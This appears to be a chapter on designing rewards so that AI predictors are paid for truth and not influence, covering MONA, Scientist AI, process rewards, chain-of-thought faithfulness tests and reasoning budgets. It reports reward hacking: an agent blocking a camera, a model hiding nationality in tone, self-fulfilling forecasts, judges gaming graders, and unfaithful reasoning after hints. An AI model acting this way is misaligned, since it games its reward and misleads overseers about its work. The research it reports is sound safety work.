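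The third test was a small grid in which a simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the round when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as its designers intended.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from them, the model again used tone to convey nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a step looks sensible, so the method misses good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a blunder. They think MONA is probably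 unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A bank-run forecast is one step, so if the regulator scores it after the event, the system can still earn reward by causing a run. The regulator's economists could instead approve forecasts for their reasoning before anyone publishes them. The system would then get no reward for causing a run, but it could still earn reward by persuading the economists.

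### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to build a predictor that has no goals to pursue through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the proposal, called Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to general-purpose agents. Scientist AI could help with research and check the actions of other AI systems.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Before training, a program converts ordinary text into records of who said what. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the program records that the society made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts from the start. This should make the predictor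 less likely to adopt the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from.

Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign given a fixed set of data. It never rewards a prediction for its effects. Developers are not even allowed to choose between two trained versions by comparing how accurate their predictions were after release. Events after release can be included in the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations.

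A separate program called a scaffold uses the predictor. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The predictor estimates how likely each action, including publishing an answer, is to cause harm, and the scaffold blocks actions that raise the risk too much.

In the newspaper example, the predictor would estimate the chance of a bank run after each possible forecast. The scaffold would find the fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 and choose one by a written rule, such as picking the least harmful. The newspaper would still influence depositors, but people could inspect and change the rule used to choose the forecast.

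Bengio and colleagues support the design with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards those errors for their effects. They have not measured either number, so the case for the bound depends on these arguments.

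The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. The program that labels claims and facts exists only as a list of requirements. The design calls for training the predictor from scratch, which gives up the advantage of starting from an existing language model.

LawZero, the Montreal organisation Bengio founded to build the system, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction.

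### Can a predictor do without influence?

The buyer can value an answer's effects without rewarding the system for them. This addresses an obvious objection to all these designs, which is that answers are useful only because someone acts on them. The city acts on the bridge analysis, and a true verdict helps it even if training rewarded only the verdict's truth.

It is harder to keep the effects of forecasts out of later choices between suppliers. A regulator who renews the contract of whichever supplier has the best record on published forecasts rewards influence, however carefully the suppliers trained their systems. Hudson lists such economic competition among the ways systems could come to influence events without being directly trained to. The regulator could reduce the problem by comparing suppliers on hidden forecasts, or on events that no forecast could affect.

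A capable system might also discover on its own that influencing outcomes raises its score. Hudson notes that if a system searches for the answer with the highest expected score, it may choose a self-fulfilling one even if it trained only on historical data. In the bank example, such a search would immediately find 1.0. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training gives a predictor no reason to develop a preference about outcomes, and that it would be very unlikely to acquire a harmful and well-coordinated one by accident. They concede that the network could still contain a hidden goal-directed process. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have acquired other aims elsewhere. These replies are good reasons to avoid rewarding influence, but a buyer still has to test whether a finished system exerts it.

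Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete "tools", systems that only answer questions. Agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for a person. They should also be better at answering questions, because they can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to stop. In the bridge case, a system that chooses to compare cold nights with hot afternoons should do better than one that processes every file in the same order.

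Branwen is probably right that choosing computations helps, but a system can do this without influencing the events it predicts. A developer can reward it for choosing calculations that lead to true verdicts on old bridge records, and its choices won't change those records. Scientist AI includes a limited version of this idea, a component that proposes useful intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. Choosing and influencing are harder to separate once a system can gather new evidence, since asking depositors whether they are worried about their bank may worry them. Branwen's economic argument is also harder to answer, because a company that loses customers while its staff approve every action will be tempted to let the system act alone.

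### Keeping competition out of deliberation

The same pressure applies to whole societies. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes deliberation, or figuring out what to believe and value, from competition for money, votes or military power. Competition can damage deliberation by rewarding beliefs that help a group win, or by forcing the group to decide before it has thought enough. Christiano hopes that trustworthy AI systems could handle the competition on people's behalf. A group could then protect its interests while its members took as long as they needed to think, and they would not have to adopt whatever outlook best helped the group compete.

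Persuasion makes it difficult to reward true answers without rewarding influence. People find their mistakes by listening to others, but a rival can use the same conversations to win support. A rival's AI system could try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that change the most minds, whether or not they are sound. A group that stopped listening to outsiders would be safe from this but would also miss good objections to its own views.

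The group could have its own AI system read outside arguments first and pass on the good ones. If the group rewarded that system based on members' approval, training would favour arguments they already liked. Rewarding accuracy would work better for factual claims that someone can eventually check, but it would help little with disagreements about values, which have no agreed answer to score against.

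## Grading the steps and checking that they mattered

Examining the reasoning as well as the conclusion helps when a question has no agreed answer to score against, or so few possible answers that a guess will often be right. A buyer may want to check whether each step is sound or whether the written steps affected the answer, and a solution can pass either check and fail the other.

### Outcome reward and process reward

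An outcome reward depends on the final answer alone, and a process reward depends on the quality of the intermediate steps. In their simplest forms, they are

$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}}=\frac{\text{sound steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

Suppose a bridge has 6 spans with 4 girders each. Every girder carries 3 sensors, and 12 sensors have failed. A system has to calculate how many still work, and the correct answer is 60.

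| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 × 3 = 72 | 72 − 12 = 60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 × 3 = 72 | 72 − 12 = 62 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 × 3 = 74 | 74 − 12 = 60 | 1 | 1/3 |

Solution C contains two mistakes that cancel out. The outcome reward gives C the same score as A and a higher score than B, whose only mistake is in the last line. The process reward scores B higher than C. A simpler grader that only compared each step's result with a reference solution would pass C's last step, because 60 is the expected number, and B and C would then tie.

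A developer can also mix the two rewards, giving the process a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

An equal mix gives C a reward of 2/3 and B only 1/3. The process needs a weight above 0.75 before B overtakes C.

Process rewards also give a weak model more to learn from. DeepSeek-R1's training compared attempts at the same problem, so an outcome reward would favour none of them if they all failed. A process reward would still favour an attempt with two sound steps over an attempt with none. But someone has to write out the correct steps or find a reliable judge of them.

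### Step advantage

Another way to value a step is to measure how much it helps. Stop the model just before the step, let it finish the problem ten times, and suppose that four of the ten continuations reach the correct answer. Now add the step and let the model finish ten more times. If seven succeed, the step has raised the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, and its advantage is 0.3. In symbols,

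$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of success from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding the step $a$. A harmful step has a negative advantage.

Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the difference in this example is about 0.21, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error falls to about 0.09.

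Step advantage values a step only as a means to the answer. It resembles the value of a computation, but it measures progress towards the answer rather than a better decision, and it subtracts nothing for the time or compute used. Grading for rigour checks whether the step follows from what came before, and may well give a different result. If the model nearly always works out that 6 × 4 = 24, writing this down hardly changes its chance of success, so the step has an advantage of about zero even though it is valid and the solution depends on it. An unsupported but correct guess that "the answer must be 60" would have a large advantage despite being invalid as a step.

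### A model rewarded for rigorous proofs

Outcome rewards are of little use for mathematical proofs, because the problem often states the conclusion and the model has to supply the steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to write proofs that a strict verifier, itself a language model, would accept.

The researchers began with 17,503 contest problems and had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The researchers then rewarded the verifier for predicting these scores. If the mathematicians gave a proof a score of $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

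Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and citing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so some of the improvement may only show that the verifier had learned which criticism the meta-verifier rated highly.

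The proof-writing model had a similar problem with its own work. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. So they rewarded it for both tasks, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model declares perfect earns nothing. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately, and a rigorous proof that the model recognises as such earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits the proof.

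As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human markers entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the results, which matters because the model had checked its own proofs and could have missed its own errors. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. A proof that passes all 64 checks is still less certain than one verified by formal proof-checking software, because the language model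 may have misread it.

The reward for the proof depends on its rigour, but the researchers do not treat rigour as an end in itself. They want a model that can check its own work on open problems, which have no known answer to compare against. The reward applies to the finished proof and the self-assessment, so a model that reached a sound proof by a wild guess loses no reward.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

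How much an outcome reward misses depends on how often cases like solution C occur. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 150 puzzle-like mathematics problems. For each problem, people wrote a short list of the steps that any correct solution needs. A judge model compared the solutions with these lists, and a formula turned its verdicts into a process score out of 10. The models answered correctly in 996 of 2,100 attempts. Of the correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less, and the researchers call these "lucky guesses".

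That label is too strong for some of them. The formula starts with the share of valid steps, subtracts up to 3 points if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference, and subtracts up to 5 more for the first error, with the largest deduction for an early one. Suppose the reference has five steps and a model writes eight, of which only the first is invalid. Seven valid steps out of eight give 8.75 points, but the two deductions reduce the score to 0.75. The judge's scores also correlated at only 0.64 with those of human markers. The 66 cases are therefore a rough count of suspicious solutions, and some may contain a single early mistake that the model later corrected.

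The mismatch is far more common when models judge other models' work. Developers often train a judge by showing it two responses to a request and rewarding it for choosing the one that people preferred. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such judges' written criticisms with criticisms by people. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 26% came with flawed criticism, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically as a judge. On a standard set of mathematics problems, all the models they tested very rarely gave a right answer with invalid reasoning.

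In one of their examples, a judge compared two explanations of the French Revolution. It correctly preferred the first, but said both were factually accurate and praised the first for its structure. The human critic had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 60% of questions and guesses the rest. If there are only two possible answers, half of its guesses succeed, so it is right 80% of the time and a quarter of its right answers are guesses. If there are a thousand equally likely answers, fewer than one in a thousand of its right answers are guesses. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning when many answers are possible, but weak evidence when there are only two responses to choose between.

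The percentages for judges may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a criticism as flawed if it did not sufficiently resemble the human one. A judge that noticed a different but real fault could therefore fail. The researchers tested several ways of making this comparison on 49 hand-labelled examples. The best method that used the main points of each criticism agreed with the labels 92% of the time, while asking a model directly whether the criticism was correct reached 73% agreement at best.

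The city's question about its bridge also has only two answers. If the city asked which of the eight girders has the crack, a blind guess about a cracked bridge would be right only one time in eight. The city has more reason to pay someone to read the analysis when it needs a yes or no, because that answer is easier to guess.

### Training a small model on each reward

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul tested how the choice of reward affects a model's answers and reasoning. They trained copies of a model with half a billion parameters on primary-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than one and a half times as long as that solution. They tested every copy on 1,319 new problems and examined the reasoning of some copies on 45 problems.

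| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid chains |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward alone gave the highest accuracy, about ten percentage points above the outcome reward alone. One likely reason is that a weak model can earn part of a process reward on problems it cannot yet solve. The process reward also covers much of what the outcome reward measures, since the last calculation in a word problem normally gives the answer.

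But the model with the most correct answers had the fewest valid chains. According to the paper's abstract, process-only training produces better steps, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. The process-only model's chains often repeated steps or contradicted themselves, and their length differed from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only model. A program that checks numbers one at a time can pass every line of an argument that makes no sense as a whole. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have helped, since the 90% mix had the most valid chains.

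Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might rank them differently and might not repeat the odd result that a little process reward was worse than none. The validity figures are even less certain, because 22% and 40% of 45 chains are only about 10 and 18 chains. Larger models may also gain less from partial credit, because they can already solve many of their training problems.

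### Deleting and shuffling steps

A chain of thought may be flawless and still have had no part in producing the answer. Suppose the system that condemns every green bridge has learned to write a correct paragraph about cold nights before each verdict. A grader who checks the paragraph will approve it, and the city will discover the problem only when the system condemns a safe green bridge. The city has to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes if it wants to find out sooner.

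Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran tests of this kind on 16 models in March 2026. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, solving word problems and answering medical questions. They split each chain of thought into sentences and made three kinds of change:

- They deleted one sentence at a time. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.
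- They showed the model one sentence on its own. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer without the others.
- They shuffled the sentences to see whether the order mattered.

They combine the first two measures into a score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If a chain has six sentences, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The results varied enormously:

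| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Word problems: necessity | Word problems: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't improve accuracy and none of its steps matter individually. They call it "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but no single step seems to matter. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the word problems right when it reasoned and 2% when it had to answer immediately, yet deleting a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

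If deleting a sentence changes the answer, the model was probably using that sentence, provided that the program read the new answer correctly. In one task, an early version of the program picked out the wrong words from Claude's answers and gave a necessity of 73%. Correcting the error lowered it to 3.5%. The results for o4-mini may contain a similar fault. A film review is either positive or negative, so even random answers would match the original about half the time. o4-mini's sufficiency was only 1.6%, which suggests that the program often failed to find an answer. In the deletion test, the same failure would count as a changed answer and inflate the 88% necessity.

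An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the test prompt includes the original question and a model given an incomplete argument can solve the problem again. This also explains how a single irrelevant sentence can seem "sufficient" for an easy film review. Even when the answer stays the same, the model may have used its reasoning to reach it the first time.

Shuffling the steps is a narrower test because it is only useful when their order matters. Shuffling a calculation should usually spoil it, because later steps depend on earlier results. But the bridge analysis might list three independent signs of a crack, which would support the verdict in any order. If shuffling that list doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still be reading every item.

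The task affects the results too. Necessity was 28% to 35% on invented reviews that mixed praise and complaint for three models whose reasoning looked decorative on ordinary reviews. When every clue in a review points the same way, removing one makes little difference. Changing the instructions had less effect. When Basu and Chakraborty asked one model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

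### Why removing a single step seldom matters

Redundancy is the most important innocent explanation for low necessity. If an analysis mentions twice that the girder's readings jump on cold nights, deleting either sentence leaves the other in place, so both look unnecessary even though the verdict may depend entirely on that fact.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this explanation out by arguing that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one route in $k$, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But the inequality implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000, and two routes are enough to explain a necessity of zero. Their result is therefore compatible with a model that used its reasoning but stated each important point twice.

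In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (April 2026), Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues studied five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with its chain of thought but got wrong at least four times in five without it, so the reasoning as a whole clearly mattered. They reported that removing a single step often had no measurable effect, so they removed many steps together.

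The researchers first deleted any step that gave away the answer. They then found the shortest opening stretch of the chain that still let the model answer correctly at least 80% of the time. They removed steps from that stretch one at a time, restoring a step whenever its removal lowered accuracy too far or made the remaining text too unlike what the model would normally write. None of the steps left at the end could be removed without breaking one of these two limits.

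Most steps were unnecessary, even when the model needed the chain as a whole. The core averaged between 18% and 31% of the opening stretch, depending on the model and the problems. On the harder set, one DeepSeek model wrote chains of about 100 steps. It needed about the first half to reach its answer, and the core was about a quarter of that half.

The researchers used signals from inside the model to choose which steps to remove first. Removing steps in random order worked almost as well, with cores of 22% to 33%. Many different sets of steps must therefore be enough to produce the answer, rather than one unique set. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chain and ranked the steps by importance, the cores were 31% to 43%, larger than with random removal in every comparison.

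The sample leaves out many chains, including some that no longer led the model to the answer once the researchers had deleted the steps that stated it. For the smallest model, only about a third of the correct chains on the harder problems survived that stage. The core is also only what is enough for the model to reach the answer again, which may differ from what it relied on the first time.

### Resampling from each step

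Deleting a step leaves a text that the model might never have written. Resampling avoids this by keeping the chain up to a certain step and letting the model continue from there. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues used resampling in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* to measure step advantage on a large scale and find out whether a reader can tell from the text which steps made a difference.

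They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had three small Qwen models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) answer each problem ten times. They sampled 50 continuations at every step. For most of the analysis, a continuation counted as a success if it reached the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The measure therefore shows which steps led the model to its conclusion. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance of success by more than 0.1.

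Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps in the test data were consequential. In one geometry solution, two remarks look equally important on the page but had different effects. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

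Du and colleagues then asked other language models to read the chains and pick out the consequential steps. The labels come from random samples, so even a perfect reader could not match all of them, and the researchers estimated the best score a reader could expect. The best untrained judge scored about one ninth of that. Judges trained for the task did better, but mostly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. When these judges flagged the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of the flagged steps in those chains were consequential, which was close to the best possible. In chains that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were, and the best possible was 72%.

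These results limit what a process reward can do. A judge can check a step's validity from the text, because whether one line follows from another does not depend on who wrote it. But a step's importance depends on what a particular model would have done without it, and a judge may not be able to tell that from the text. A developer who asks a judge to reward "useful" steps will therefore often reward the wrong ones. Nikankin and colleagues found that small classifiers reading a model's internal activity could distinguish important steps from removable ones about 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

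Resampling can also detect outside influence. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 everyday moral dilemmas, with and without a hint about what an expert thought. Without the hint, 58% of its answers included at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with the hint. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, though the model still wrote out an argument.

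A step can have a low advantage without being for show. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can evaluate from any starting point. Working out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have worked it out anyway. They also report that when the smallest model used its longer "thinking" mode, the share of responses that were already likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But the continuations contain reasoning too, so a high chance of success at the start does not show that the model could have answered without reasoning.

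The method also takes a lot of compute. A chain of 100 steps needs about 5,000 continuations, and the researchers had to exclude the longest chains produced in thinking mode. They tested only small models, mostly with that mode switched off, so the proportion of consequential steps in a leading 2026 model could be quite different.

### When a model writes for its grader

Once training rewards the steps, the model learns to write steps that score well. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their judges for mentioning as many of the human critic's points as possible. The judges learned to produce a great many criticisms, some of which were bound to match. Their training scores rose while their performance on other tests fell. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. After long training, the judges learned to repeat the same good criticism. The process reward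 kept rising while the share of correct choices fell, and the researchers had to tell the grader to look for repetition.

They also withheld the process reward whenever the judge chose the wrong response, because wrong choices almost always came with flawed criticism. This rule prevents a model from being rewarded for impressive reasoning that ends in a wrong choice, but it would also deny any reward to a system that reached a wrong answer by reasoning faultlessly from mislabelled sensors.

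A buyer should therefore be wary of a process score from the grader used to train the model. A sample marked by experts who played no part in training is better evidence, as in the final marking of DeepSeek's proofs. The deletion test can add to this evidence for one or two dollars per model and task, by Basu and Chakraborty's estimate.

But a developer who rewards the result of the deletion test will spoil that test too. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when removing a random step changes its answer. They tried this on a small model with 200 problems, but did not measure afterwards whether the steps were necessary. A model could satisfy such a reward by never repeating a fact or checking a result, because removing a second calculation that confirms the first doesn't change the answer. It would then skip a check that the city would want before closing a bridge.

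## Setting a reasoning budget for an agent

A second check on a girder is worth doing only if it improves the city's decision enough to justify the tokens it uses and the time people spend waiting for it. Someone who sets a budget for machine reasoning has to make this comparison before the reasoning starts, often for many questions at once.

### Putting a price on tokens and time

A buyer can set a budget in four steps:

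1. Set a price per token and a price per hour or second of delay.
2. Estimate, in money, how much the next block of thinking would improve the result.
3. Stop when that gain no longer covers the price, as Russell and Wefald's value of computation implies.
4. When several questions share a budget, give the next block to the question where it gains the most per token.

For a large decision, delay usually costs far more than tokens. Suppose a second pass over the bridge records takes a day and uses two million tokens at $10 per million. The tokens cost $20, while keeping the bridge shut for the day costs $50,000. Even a hundredfold rise in the token price would hardly affect the city's choice.

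Token prices matter more for small questions that a buyer asks thousands of times. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table applies the procedure to their results, assuming a right answer is worth $1.

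| Tokens | Accuracy | Net value at 1 cent per 1,000 tokens | Net value at 3 cents per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 35.8 cents | 31.8 cents |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 42.5 cents | 34.5 cents |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 44.2 cents | 32.2 cents |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 45.8 cents | 29.8 cents |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 43.8 cents | 19.8 cents |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 38.9 cents | 6.9 cents |

If tokens are the only cost, at one cent per thousand, the best budget in the table is 8,000 tokens. If waiting also costs a tenth of a cent per second and the model writes 50 tokens a second, a thousand tokens cost three cents in total, and the best budget falls to 4,000.

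Zhou and colleagues use a similar formula, in which $t$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters:

$$U_\lambda(t)=\text{accuracy}(t)-\lambda\,\frac{t}{16{,}000}$$

The three-cent price corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.48. They recommend stopping at about 6,000 tokens for a $\lambda$ of 0.5, although 4,000 tokens scores higher based on their own accuracy figures.

A buyer can make a table like this from old questions with known answers, but an average hides large differences between questions. On another set of problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A single limit would waste tokens on the easy problems or stop the reasoning too early on the hard ones.

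### When several questions share a budget

Suppose the city can make only two passes over its records and has two bridges like the one above. The first pass on either bridge is worth $1.34 million. A second pass on the same bridge is worth only about $90,000 on average, since it helps only after a "sound" report. The city should therefore give each bridge one pass, because using both on one bridge would give up the $1.34 million gain from a first pass on the other.

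In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models make this kind of comparison themselves. They assembled mathematics exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions, 50 of each length. The model saw all the questions and their point values at once and had one token budget for the whole exam. The researchers instructed it to maximize its total score, and it could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. They collected the final answers separately, so writing them down used none of the budget.

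The researchers then split each chain of thought at the question labels and counted the tokens used on each question. The table gives rank correlations averaged over seven models. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
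| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Point values had almost no effect on how the models allocated tokens. The models mostly worked through the exam in order and used fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams. They used more tokens on harder questions, but this effect shrank as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues infer that the models did not set tokens aside for hard questions in advance, but kept going once they were working on one.

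As a result, the models never reached many of the questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones, where they wrote nothing on half of the questions.

Skipping questions makes sense if the models skip the right ones. To check whether they did, the researchers had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They defined a question's value as its points divided by the tokens the model used, or zero if the answer was wrong. In one set of ten-question exams, 59% of the questions the models worked on were among the best value, the same share that random choice would give, but 76% were among the earliest in the exam. The models also spent about a third of their tokens on questions they had answered wrongly even with the large budget.

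Asking for a plan helped only a little. When the prompt said that questions differed in difficulty and told the five smaller models to plan their token use, they worked on 54% of the questions in the long exams, up from 40%. They spread their tokens more evenly but did not favour the questions worth the most points, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

The order of the questions affected the two strongest models most. In some exams the easy questions were worth the most points, so answering in order was close to the best strategy if those questions came first. When the hard, low-value questions came first, the scores of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro fell by 16 to 19 points on average. The smaller models mostly scored about the same either way.

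Those smaller models were two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Stronger models may divide a budget better, but the large losses of the two DeepSeek-V4 models suggest that being good at individual questions is not enough. The models also had to keep track of how much of the budget they had used, since the prompt stated the total only at the start.

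A buyer can avoid part of the problem by dividing the budget before the model sees the questions. Fan and colleagues compared a shared budget with an equal split in which the model answered each question separately. On five-question exams, the shared budget scored an average of 2.6 points higher. On twenty-question exams, all seven models did better with the equal split, by an average of 5.0 points, although some of that gain may come from seeing only one question at a time. A buyer who knows that one bridge matters ten times as much as another can improve on an equal split.

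### When longer thinking loses the right answer

In the accuracy table above, the last 4,000 tokens made the model slightly less accurate. Researchers call this overthinking. In one counting problem that Zhou and colleagues describe, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. It then changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice.

The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the other 10 its text became repetitive or unfocused.

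These cases show that longer thinking can lose correct answers, but the paper has weaker evidence about when the losses outweigh the gains. According to its counts, the model lost more correct answers than it gained from about 7,000 tokens onwards, with 60 losses against 55 gains. Each count is supposed to include every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should fall as the starting budget rises. Instead, the number of losses rises from 31 to 83. Accuracy on the competition problems also fell by only about half a problem out of 60. On 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

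The method may have caused some of the errors. If the model tried to finish before its budget ran out, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Accuracy also fell with length among 312 answers for which the model had written more than 8,000 tokens without this prompting. But models tend to write more about harder problems, so accuracy would fall with length even if the extra thinking did no harm. The study covered only two models, both with 32 billion parameters.

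Splitting a reasoning budget across several short attempts may work better than using it all on one long attempt. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 thinking tokens for each problem in a set of competition problems. One long attempt solved 66.7% of them, and a majority vote of three shorter attempts solved 63.3%. When the model made three attempts and used a fourth call to merge them into one answer, it solved 80%. With a weaker DeepSeek model, the merged attempts and the single long attempt both solved 40%, so the advantage depends on the model.

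### A controller that chooses the next piece of work

An agent working on a long task has more to decide than when to stop. If it has a promising proof with one doubtful step, it could try to repair that step, check the rest of the argument or start again. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, gave these decisions to a separate controller, which assigns work to other model calls or to coding agents. The controller repeats four stages:

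1. It reviews new results and updates a short summary of progress.
2. It proposes several possible next pieces of work without being told how much budget is left, so that it does not dismiss expensive ideas too early.
3. It compares the proposals with the remaining budget and picks one.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier results they will see.

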